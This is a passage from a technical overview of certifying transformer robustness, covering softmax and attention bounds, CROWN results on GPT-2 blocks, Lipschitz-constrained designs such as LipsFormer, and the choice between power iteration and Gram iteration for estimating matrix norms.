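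Other verifiers have narrower uses. Rezazadeh and Davoodi's method finds the tightest softmax bound that separate score intervals allow, but it can't account for the same token affecting both a score and a value. Ataei gives an example in which raising a token's score lowers its value. In this example, any bound computed from the two ranges alone combines the highest score with the highest value, which no input produces, and its error is proportional to the radius. For sparsemax, a softmax variant that can return exact zeros, mixed-integer programming finds the exact worst case. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the input many times and takes a vote, so its guarantee is only probabilistic.

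Linear bounds and the conic relaxation apply to a known region around a known input, while quadratic constraints can cover all inputs at once. The linear and conic methods are therefore more useful at present for certifying one text at a time. Applying them to a feedback loop would first require a proof that the loop's signals stay within the chosen region.

### Whole blocks and whole transformers

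A separate test in Ataei's paper does include layer normalization. It changes one token at the input of a GPT-2 block and follows the change through the block and the next block's first normalization. It then subtracts the linear part of the change and bounds the remainder. CROWN performed poorly here, with a bound typically more than a hundred times the largest remainder found by a search.

Normalization was probably not the main source of the excess. The theorem on separate bounds predicts how much each operation contributes. The block's elementwise activation function and the products of attention weights and values accounted for 79% to 92% of the predicted total, leaving at most 21% for everything else, including the normalization layers. Ataei ran only CROWN on this problem, so the test doesn't show how well a semidefinite method would handle normalization.

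Certifying a whole transformer is harder still. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 survey of networks designed to have a known Lipschitz constant, Brau, Piras and colleagues write that they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz-constrained transformers more useful for stable training than for certification. Ordinary attention has no global Lipschitz constant, because the product of query and key lets its slope grow without limit as the tokens grow. Therefore, no choice of softmax multiplier can give a complete attention layer a finite Lipschitz bound over all inputs.

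Some designers change the architecture instead. Brau and colleagues describe LipsFormer, which replaces the dot product of query and key with a scaled cosine similarity, and replaces layer normalization with plain centring. They attribute the second change to the steep slope of layer normalization near zero variance. Even with $\varepsilon$ in the formula, the slope is bounded by about 316 per layer, which is far too large to multiply over many layers.

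The survey also describes a numerical risk for the simplest multiplier methods, which need the norms of many matrices. Power iteration, the usual way to compute these norms, approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, the Lipschitz bound can be too small and the certificate invalid. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above.
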